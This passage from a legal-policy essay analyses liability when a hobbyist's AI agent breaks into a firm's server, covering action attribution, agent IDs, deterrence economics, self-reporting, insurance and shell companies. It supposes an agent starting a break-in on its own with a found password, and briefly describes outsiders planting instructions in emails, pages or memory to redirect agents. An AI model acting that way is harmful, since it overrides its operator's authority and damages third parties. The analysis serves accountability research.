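Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting each action into one of four categories: the operator directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence is too weak to decide. If the hobbyist wrote "get into this firm's server", the break-in belongs in the first category. If the hobbyist wrote "find my invoice" and the agent tried a password it had found, the second fits better. A break-in during a scheduled task with no related message would probably belong in the third.

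The transcripts are easy to misread. When an OpenClaw agent creates a second agent to help it, the second agent's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who opened only that file might conclude that the hobbyist had ordered the break-in.

An outsider may also have manipulated the agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that it read. The planted text may appear in the transcript just before the agent changed its behavior. It will be much harder to find if it entered the agent's memory weeks earlier, because OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text the model received at each step. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the manipulation either. Gruber and Hilgert point out that some providers release only a summary of it, and cite research showing that written reasoning often omits what influenced a model's answer.

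The simulations that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested also have limits, because an agent may act differently each time it repeats a task. In tests, the same request for a reminder sometimes led to a scheduled job and sometimes to a changed instruction file. Simulations could therefore show how often the hobbyist's agent breaks in, but not why it did so on the night in question.

This uncertainty helps a defendant most in a criminal trial, where a reasonable chance that an outsider manipulated the agent could defeat a charge that requires intent. In a negligence claim, the firm may not need to know what prompted the break-in. If requiring approval for new logins would have stopped the agent in either case, failing to require it can be the careless act that caused the loss.

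### Tying agents to people

Finding an operator would take much less time if agents carried a link to the person behind them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to certain outputs, such as purchases, to link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving a separate ID to each running instance of a system, which is roughly a single chat session. The ID could also link to any agents that the instance created.

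Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name of the operator behind an ID and release it when someone needs it for legal action. The firm might then need one order instead of several. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, but in the *Cameron* case the police knew both the plate and the registered keeper and still could not identify the driver. People can also lend or steal agent IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that a forged ID could lead to false accusations, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

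The Autonomy Under Law design, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would go further by registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or companies. Software would check each agent's legal permissions as it acted. Existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Under this design, registration could become a condition of taking part in the economy, and organisations would admit only registered agents.

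Platforms could also check identities without waiting for a new system. Shambaugh has called for rules that make operators traceable and that platforms must enforce. GitHub's terms already require a human to take responsibility for an automated account, but an email address is enough to open one.

| Proposal | Who would have to adopt it | Could people running their own models ignore it? | Cost to privacy and lawful anonymity |
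|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Companies that run agents, and services that ask for IDs | Yes, except where a service requires an ID | Services could track a user's activity through the ID |
| Names held by an intermediary | Platforms and a trusted record holder | Yes, but platforms could refuse them access | A leak or government demand could expose a whistleblower |
| Platform identity checks | Each platform | Only by using platforms that don't check | Human users may also have to prove who they are |
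| Autonomy Under Law registration | Governments, a registry, and organisations that deal with agents | Yes on their own computers, but many organisations might exclude them | Every registered agent would have an identified person or company behind it |

None of these schemes can force a model on a private computer to identify itself. They work only when the agent needs another service's permission to act. They are therefore useful for payments, emails and public posts, but much less useful for a break-in. The hobbyist's agent might use a stolen password to enter a server that doesn't require an ID, and only the accounts it had used beforehand would help identify the hobbyist. A service may also struggle to tell an agent without an ID from a person using a browser.

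Strict ID requirements could be unfair to people who run agents at home for harmless purposes. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves open how they would obtain IDs, and warns that services might lock them out or push them towards a company's model. It suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. It also recommends limited trials in which agents without IDs could still use a service, perhaps at a slower rate.

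South Korea's experience with identity checks is a reason for caution. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, partly because it had driven users to foreign websites without clearly reducing illegal posts. A similar law in the United States would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

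A narrower rule would be easier to defend. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, IDs are most justified when an agent makes large financial transactions or contacts people. Large payments seem the better place to start, because banks already check customers' identities and few people expect to make such payments anonymously. Requiring IDs for every message would cover attacks on people's reputations, but it would also affect a whistleblower who used an agent to contact a journalist. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether agent identity schemes would work at scale, and listed cost and tamper resistance among the unsolved problems.

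## Whether personal liability makes operators careful or makes them hide

An operator who fears a lawsuit can make the agent safer or make themselves harder to find. The MJ Rathbun operator put more effort into staying anonymous than into making the agent safer. If most operators reacted that way, heavier personal liability might leave more defendants unidentified without reducing the number of victims.

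No published study appears to have measured how people who run AI agents respond to the threat of liability. The best substitutes are an economic model of deterrence and research on other people, mostly drivers, who can choose between taking care and escaping liability.

### Expected penalties and small savings

Economists usually start from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. In this approach, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A 25% chance of losing $20,000 and a 5% chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected penalty of $5,000. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, Becker argues that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) restate this argument in *Optimal Law Enforcement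 with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

That works only if offenders can pay, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. The firm's $200,000 claim is therefore no more frightening to the hobbyist than a claim for $20,000.

Suppose for now that the firm always finds the hobbyist. Without precautions, a 5% chance of losing $20,000 costs $1,000 on average, less than the $2,000 the precautions cost, so a purely selfish hobbyist would skip them. Under negligence law, taking precautions removes the liability, so they are worth their cost once the hobbyist has more than $40,000. Under strict liability, a careful hobbyist still has a 1% chance of having to pay, so the threshold rises to $50,000. Shavell proved that, in general, people with limited assets begin to take proper care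 at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

Having little in savings also affects whether the hobbyist runs the agent at all. On the same assumptions, the hobbyist would run it if it were worth more than $1,000 to them, even though the expected harm is $10,000.

The $20,000 figure may understate what the hobbyist could lose, because a court can also order deductions from future wages. But American bankruptcy law lets people cancel most debts for careless harm. In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the Supreme Court let a doctor who carried no malpractice insurance cancel a patient's judgment against him, because he had not meant to injure her. An operator who told an agent to do damage could not count on having the debt canceled.

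Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes defendants who can't pay from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. Bankruptcy rules and insurance can help with the first problem, but not when nobody can name the defendant.

### When hiding is cheaper than care

*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) extends Becker's model to include what offenders spend on avoiding capture. It concludes that the highest possible fine is not always the best one, because offenders may respond by spending more on avoidance.

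The hobbyist case, with invented figures, shows how this could happen. Suppose the firm has a 25% chance of identifying the hobbyist, who can cut that chance to 5% by spending $300 on anonymity before starting the agent. The calculation assumes that the hobbyist knows all the probabilities, cares only about the average cost, pays the full penalty if caught (even after taking precautions), and faces no extra punishment for hiding.

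| Situation | Do nothing | Hide | Take precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 at stake, 25% chance of being caught | $250 | $350 | $2,050 |
| $100,000 at stake, 25% chance of being caught | $1,250 | $550 | $2,250 |
| $100,000 at stake, 90% chance of being caught, hiding impossible | $4,500 | Not available | $2,900 |

In the first row, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5% × 25% × $20,000, or $250. Hiding costs $300 plus an expected penalty of $50, and precautions cost $2,000 plus the same $50. Doing nothing is cheapest, so liability doesn't change this hobbyist's behavior.

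The second row raises the penalty to $100,000. Since the hobbyist has only $20,000, the rest would have to come from something other than damages, such as a prison sentence, which the hobbyist would badly want to avoid. Hiding is now the cheapest option, so the heavier penalty makes the operator harder to find without making the agent any safer.

On these figures, hiding is a better choice for the operator than precautions alone, whatever the penalty. Each reduces the chance of paying from 1.25% to 0.25%, but hiding costs $300 and precautions cost $2,000. Hiding becomes worthwhile once more than about $30,000 is at stake. The operator would take precautions as well as hiding only if more than $1 million were at stake.

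In the third row, the hobbyist takes precautions because the firm will probably identify them anyway. But a high chance of being caught isn't enough if too little money is at stake. With $20,000 at stake and a 90% chance of being caught, taking precautions would cost $2,180 and doing nothing would cost $900.

A negligence rule gives the operator a better reason to stay visible, because someone who took reasonable care owes nothing. Taking precautions then costs a flat $2,000, which is cheaper than hiding once more than $680,000 is at stake. That is still a very large sum for a private person. Real lawsuits also cost innocent defendants money, so a careful hobbyist who expects to spend $10,000 proving they took reasonable care has some reason to stay anonymous too.

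The result depends most on how much precautions cost the hobbyist. If the developers of agent software made safe settings the default, reducing that cost to $100 of extra effort, the hobbyist would take precautions in both of the first two rows, at $150 and $350. This change would have more effect than multiplying the penalty by five.

The model leaves out conscience, embarrassment and ignorance. Many hobbyists would take simple precautions because they don't want to hurt anyone, and many have never thought about liability. Anonymity doesn't prove that someone is trying to avoid a lawsuit, since plenty of people use pseudonyms online for ordinary reasons.

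### Certainty and severity

Research on crime supports the model's emphasis on the chance of being caught. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews this research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One reason is that someone who is arrested can lose their job and their friends' respect, whatever the sentence.

Some of the best evidence comes from young people reaching the age when adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. In Florida, offending fell by a tiny, statistically insignificant amount at 18. In a national survey, young men who reached the adult age put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but the crimes they reported committing showed no convincing change. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that imposed longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect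 on gun homicides.

Severity sometimes matters. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious offence carried a sentence of 25 years or more, and people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. Nagin notes that the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In one experiment, the threat of imminent jail time, even a short stay, made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. The courts already knew who those people were, so the result applies more to an operator the firm has identified than to one who is still anonymous.

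These studies mostly concern crimes such as theft and violence. Civil liability for carelessness may work differently, and some evidence suggests that it makes people more careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that laws restricting people's right to sue over car accidents led to more road deaths. This finding may not apply to hobbyists, who, unlike most drivers, have neither insurance nor a number plate.

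### Drivers who leave the scene

Hit-and-run accidents are a closer comparison, because the driver has caused harm and must choose between staying and fleeing. In *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety*, Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017) studied a California law that let immigrants without legal status get driving licences from January 2015. The state issued more than 600,000 of these licences in the first year.

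*Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?* (Duan, 2017) reports that a law granting these licences reduced the rate of hit-and-run accidents by between 7% and 10% in 2015, or about 4,000 accidents, while the total number of accidents did not change noticeably. Because more drivers stayed at the scene, about $17 million of costs moved from victims to the drivers at fault and their insurers. The study used monthly accident records from 2006 to 2015 and estimates of how many new licences went to each county.

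The likely explanation is that the law made it less risky for drivers to stay at the scene. Denning writes in *Study Suggests that Licensing Unauthorized Immigrants Improves Traffic Safety* that officials could not use the new licence as a reason to investigate someone's immigration status, and licensed drivers no longer risked losing their cars for driving without one. Most of them had already been driving before they got a licence, which would explain why the number of accidents stayed the same.

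A later study, *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula, 2023), found a larger effect for fatal accidents. It compared four states that issued such licences with Arizona and Texas, which did not, from 1990 to 2019. The share of road deaths that involved a hit-and-run fell by 20% to more than 50%, depending on the statistical method. These estimates vary widely and come from only six states, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

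These findings offer some hope that operators would come forward, but they do not show that lowering liability for the harm itself would have the same effect. Drivers who stayed at the scene still had to pay for the damage, but they faced less risk of deportation or losing the car. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a promise that operators who registered an agent, or admitted that it had caused harm, would not be penalised for something else, such as breaking the model's licence terms.

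Studies of drink-driving laws deal more directly with penalties for the dangerous conduct. *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) found that hit-and-run deaths rose by 8.3% as American states lowered the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08% between 1982 and 2008. Other road deaths showed no similar rise. A driver who flees after drinking may be sober by the time the police find them, much as an operator who delays may have no logs left.

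Penalties can also make people both more careful and more likely to hide. Ohio made jail and licence suspension more likely for drunk drivers. Time reported on a Purdue University study of 500,000 accidents in the state, which found that alcohol-related accidents fell by 20% but hit-and-runs by drunk drivers rose by 8%. Researchers can't easily tell whether a driver who escaped was drunk, but if both figures are right, the law may well have been worth having despite its side effect.

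*The Effects of Increasing Penalties in Drunk Driving Laws* (García-Echalar and Rau, 2020) provides clearer evidence that harsher penalties can help. A 2014 Chilean law that only raised penalties brought a lasting fall in accidents and injuries, but not in deaths, and heavy drinkers did not drink less.

*Stay or Flee?* (Castriota and Tonin, 2019) most clearly separates the two parts of Becker's model, the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. It used records of every accident in Italy between 1996 and 2016 that injured or killed someone, and compared the same hours of the day just before and after the clocks changed, when traffic was similar but the light was different. Darkness, which makes number plates harder to read, made drivers around 20% more likely to flee. Two laws that increased the penalties for fleeing, including one in 2003 that raised the maximum prison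 term from three months to twelve, had no significant short-term effect.

Drivers decide whether to flee in seconds, often in shock, whereas an operator can plan for anonymity weeks before the agent causes harm. That should make operators more responsive to penalties than Italian drivers were, but they could also respond more by hiding rather than by taking care.

### Rewards for coming forward

A legislature could encourage people to report their own offences by reducing the penalty for those who do. Kaplow and Shavell propose that people who report should always pay a penalty equal to the average they would face by staying silent, or slightly less. After the break-in, a hobbyist who stays silent has a 25% chance of losing $20,000, an average loss of $5,000. If the penalty after reporting were $4,900, the hobbyist would do better to report. The penalty would deter the original carelessness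 almost as much as before, and nobody would have to pay for an investigation.

An operator who has already hidden needs a larger discount to come forward. With a 5% chance of being caught, the operator expects to lose only $1,000 by staying silent, and would report only if the penalty for reporting were lower than that. But an operator who knows about the discount in advance may never pay for anonymity, an advantage that *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) describes. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) found that the best scheme gets people with a high risk of being caught to report, and leaves others out. A discount would therefore attract operators who use hosted models under their own names more than those who have hidden well.

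Innes (1999) points out in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that early reports also let people repair damage sooner. This could be worth more to the firm than the money. If the firm heard about the break-in the same night, it could change its passwords before anyone else used them, and it would know which files to check.

The main difficulty is that a reduced fine does not reduce damages. A hobbyist who reports the break-in gives the firm the evidence it needs to take the whole $20,000, so a smaller fine would not persuade the hobbyist to report. A workable scheme would have to limit damages too. If prompt reporting capped the hobbyist's payment at $5,000, the firm would on average be no worse off, because its 25% chance of collecting $20,000 without a report is also worth $5,000. Victims might still find it hard to accept that the person who harmed them could keep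 $15,000 in savings.

The Trump administration has so far relied on threats. On 9 October 2026, its AI task force told companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and that it would not tolerate delay, but it did not specify the consequences (reported by Eastland). The task force was addressing developers, and it promised them nothing in return for disclosure.

A duty to report could also cover private operators, just as hit-and-run laws cover private drivers. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that making drivers stop and give their names violated their right not to incriminate themselves. A similar rule for agent operators would cover the warned operator, who knew what the agent had done, but it would cover someone who never read the logs only if it also required operators to check them.

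Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to send NASA confidential reports of errors that caused no accident. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives any fine or licence suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, or people with a recent previous violation.

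A reporting system like the one for pilots would suit near misses with agents. An operator who had been warned about an agent could report how it probed a stranger's server during a test, and developers could fix the cause before it happened elsewhere. At present that operator has good reason to stay silent, because the report would be evidence of recklessness if the agent later broke into a server. Hobbyists have no equivalent of a pilot's licence that a regulator could agree not to penalise, so the reward for reporting would have to take a different form.

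Security researchers already have some protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith research, meaning work done only to find or fix security flaws and designed to avoid harm. This policy could help someone whose agent strayed outside a careful test. It would not cover the hobbyist, whose agent wasn't doing research, and it does not stop a state prosecutor from bringing charges or the firm from suing.

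In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) discusses a broader bargain in which companies receive immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. A private person could hardly afford an audit, but a cheaper version of the bargain might protect operators who used a recommended configuration, kept their logs and reported incidents promptly. It would need to exclude anyone who knowingly weakened a model's safeguards without testing the result.

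### Insurance

Insurance could compensate the injured firm, but the hobbyist has little reason to buy it. If someone with $20,000 insures against a $200,000 claim, nine-tenths of the premium covers losses that the firm would otherwise have borne. Shavell found that people with few enough assets will rationally buy no insurance.

A legislature could make insurance compulsory for some agents, as most countries do for cars. If the risk in the example is annual and victims could always identify the operator, a premium that just covered expected claims would be $10,000 a year without precautions and $2,000 with them. The hobbyist could save $8,000 by spending $2,000 on precautions, and would have to give up the agent if it was not worth the combined cost of the premium and precautions. If victims could identify only a quarter of operators, the premiums would be $2,500 and $500, and the $2,000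 saving would only just cover the precautions.

Shavell showed that compulsory full cover leads people to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their precautions, and no care if insurers cannot, because the insured then have nothing to lose. Weil and colleagues suggest tying premiums to safety standards and certification. An insurer could check that a hobbyist's agent has a spending cap and requires approval before new logins, but the hobbyist could turn both off the next day. The insurer could require logs and refuse to cover an agent whose settings had changed. A refusal would leave the victim unpaid unless the law made the insurer pay first, as British law does for self-driving cars.

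Making people visible does not automatically get them insured either. Lueders and Mumper found in *Driving while unauthorized* that California's licensing law had no measurable effect on how many drivers bought insurance or what they paid for it.

Household policies are unlikely to fill the gap. Standard American homeowner's insurance covers accidental injury to other people and damage to their physical property. It generally does not cover corrupted data or purely financial loss, and coverage for harm to reputation often requires an extra policy term. The hobbyist's insurer would therefore have good grounds to reject the firm's claim.

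Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from some business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability insurance for harm arising from generative AI. These exclusions could affect a freelancer who runs an agent for clients and assumes an ordinary business policy covers it. Specialist AI cover exists, but insurers sell it mainly to companies.

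Some of the cost will probably fall on victims' own insurance. The firm could buy cyber cover that pays for investigators and lost income whether or not anyone finds the operator. Drivers similarly insure themselves against being hit by someone uninsured. The cover would pay the firm quickly, but the firm would pay premiums for a risk the hobbyist created.

### Compensation funds

A compensation fund pays victims when nobody else can. Shavell points to public funds in New Jersey and New York for people injured in car accidents. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, pays victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Bianca Cameron, who could not sue the unknown driver who hit her, could have claimed from the Bureau.

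A fund for agent harms would work best if serious losses were rare. A million operators paying $20 a year each could cover 100 losses of $200,000 a year, or one for every 10,000 agents. An agent like the hobbyist's, with a 5% risk, would be 500 times as likely to cause such a loss. A flat fee would make people with harmless agents pay for those who had weakened their models' safeguards, so the fund would need to charge by risk or recover money from careless operators after paying their victims.

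Collecting the money would also be difficult. The government could add a small charge to subscriptions for hosted models, but people who download a model and run it at home would pay nothing, while their victims could still claim. A charge on publishers of open-weight models would fall on projects with no income. General taxation would avoid both problems, but it would make people who never use agents pay for those who do.

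Haykel presents no-fault compensation as a way to help victims quickly without arguing about blame. Speed matters to a small firm whose systems are down. But if a fund replaced lawsuits completely, the hobbyist would lose even the weak incentive that $20,000 provides, so a fund makes more sense as an addition to liability than as a substitute.

### Shell companies

An operator with more to lose might try to avoid personal liability by running the agent through a company. One commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* predicted that individuals would form limited liability companies solely to run AI. The company would own the accounts and start the agent, and a firm harmed by the agent would win a judgment against a company with no money. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically required no minimum capital to form a company, and this is still true.

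Limited liability protects a company's owners from its debts, but it does not excuse their own wrongs. In the United States, a hobbyist who personally retrained the model, removed the login check and left the agent running would normally remain liable for doing so carelessly. A company also does not protect its owners from prosecution for crimes they commit through it.

English law gives company directors somewhat more protection where the harm is purely financial. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a director was not personally liable for his company's negligent advice, because he had not taken on personal responsibility towards the claimants. The claimants had chosen to deal with the company, so it is uncertain how far the case would help a director whose company's AI agent broke into a stranger's server.

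A company gives more protection to someone who finances agents than to someone who runs them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian. Its owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that thin insurance and few assets were not enough to make him pay personally. Courts will look past a company if its owner treats its money as their own or uses the company for fraud. But an investor who kept separate accounts for ten companies with two agents each could cite *Walkovszky*.

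Forming a company would probably be a waste of money for the hobbyist. California charges limited liability companies at least $800 a year in tax, and the expected cost of doing nothing was only $250. An operator with a house and $500,000 in savings has more reason to consider forming one. Some American states also let people form companies without publicly naming the owners, so a company can hide an operator's identity as well as limit their liability. Requiring insurance for the agent, whoever owns it, would deal with both uses better than making companies harder to form.

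### Compensation and norms

Liability also compensates victims. It lets the firm recover something, and $20,000 could keep a small business open for another month. Shavell (2005) gives better compensation for victims as a reason to require assets or insurance, apart from their effect on care. The hobbyist in the example is also poorer than many operators. An engineer with $300,000 in savings could pay the whole judgment, and it would be strange to excuse the engineer because other people could not pay.

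Victims still recover very little on average. With a 25% chance of finding a hobbyist who has $20,000, the firm can expect to recover $5,000 of its $200,000 loss before legal fees. For Scott Shambaugh, money might matter less than a public finding that the accusations were false, or an order to take them down. A court can grant either one even against someone with no savings.

Court judgments can also change the behaviour of people who don't fear being sued. If a court held that leaving an agent unattended overnight with a browser and a payment card was careless, tutorials might start to include the warning and developers might change their default settings. Suppose 10,000 people run agents like the hobbyist's, and one in ten takes the precautions only because they now know a reasonable person would. Those 1,000 people would together spend $2 million and prevent $8 million of expected harm,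 even though the threat of damages had not made the precautions worth their cost to any of them.

However, a court can set a standard only if someone sues, and few firms would spend tens of thousands of dollars suing a hobbyist who has $20,000. The first clear rulings are more likely to involve operators who are wealthy, insured or running agents for a business. Judges would then have to decide how much of that standard to apply to someone experimenting at home.
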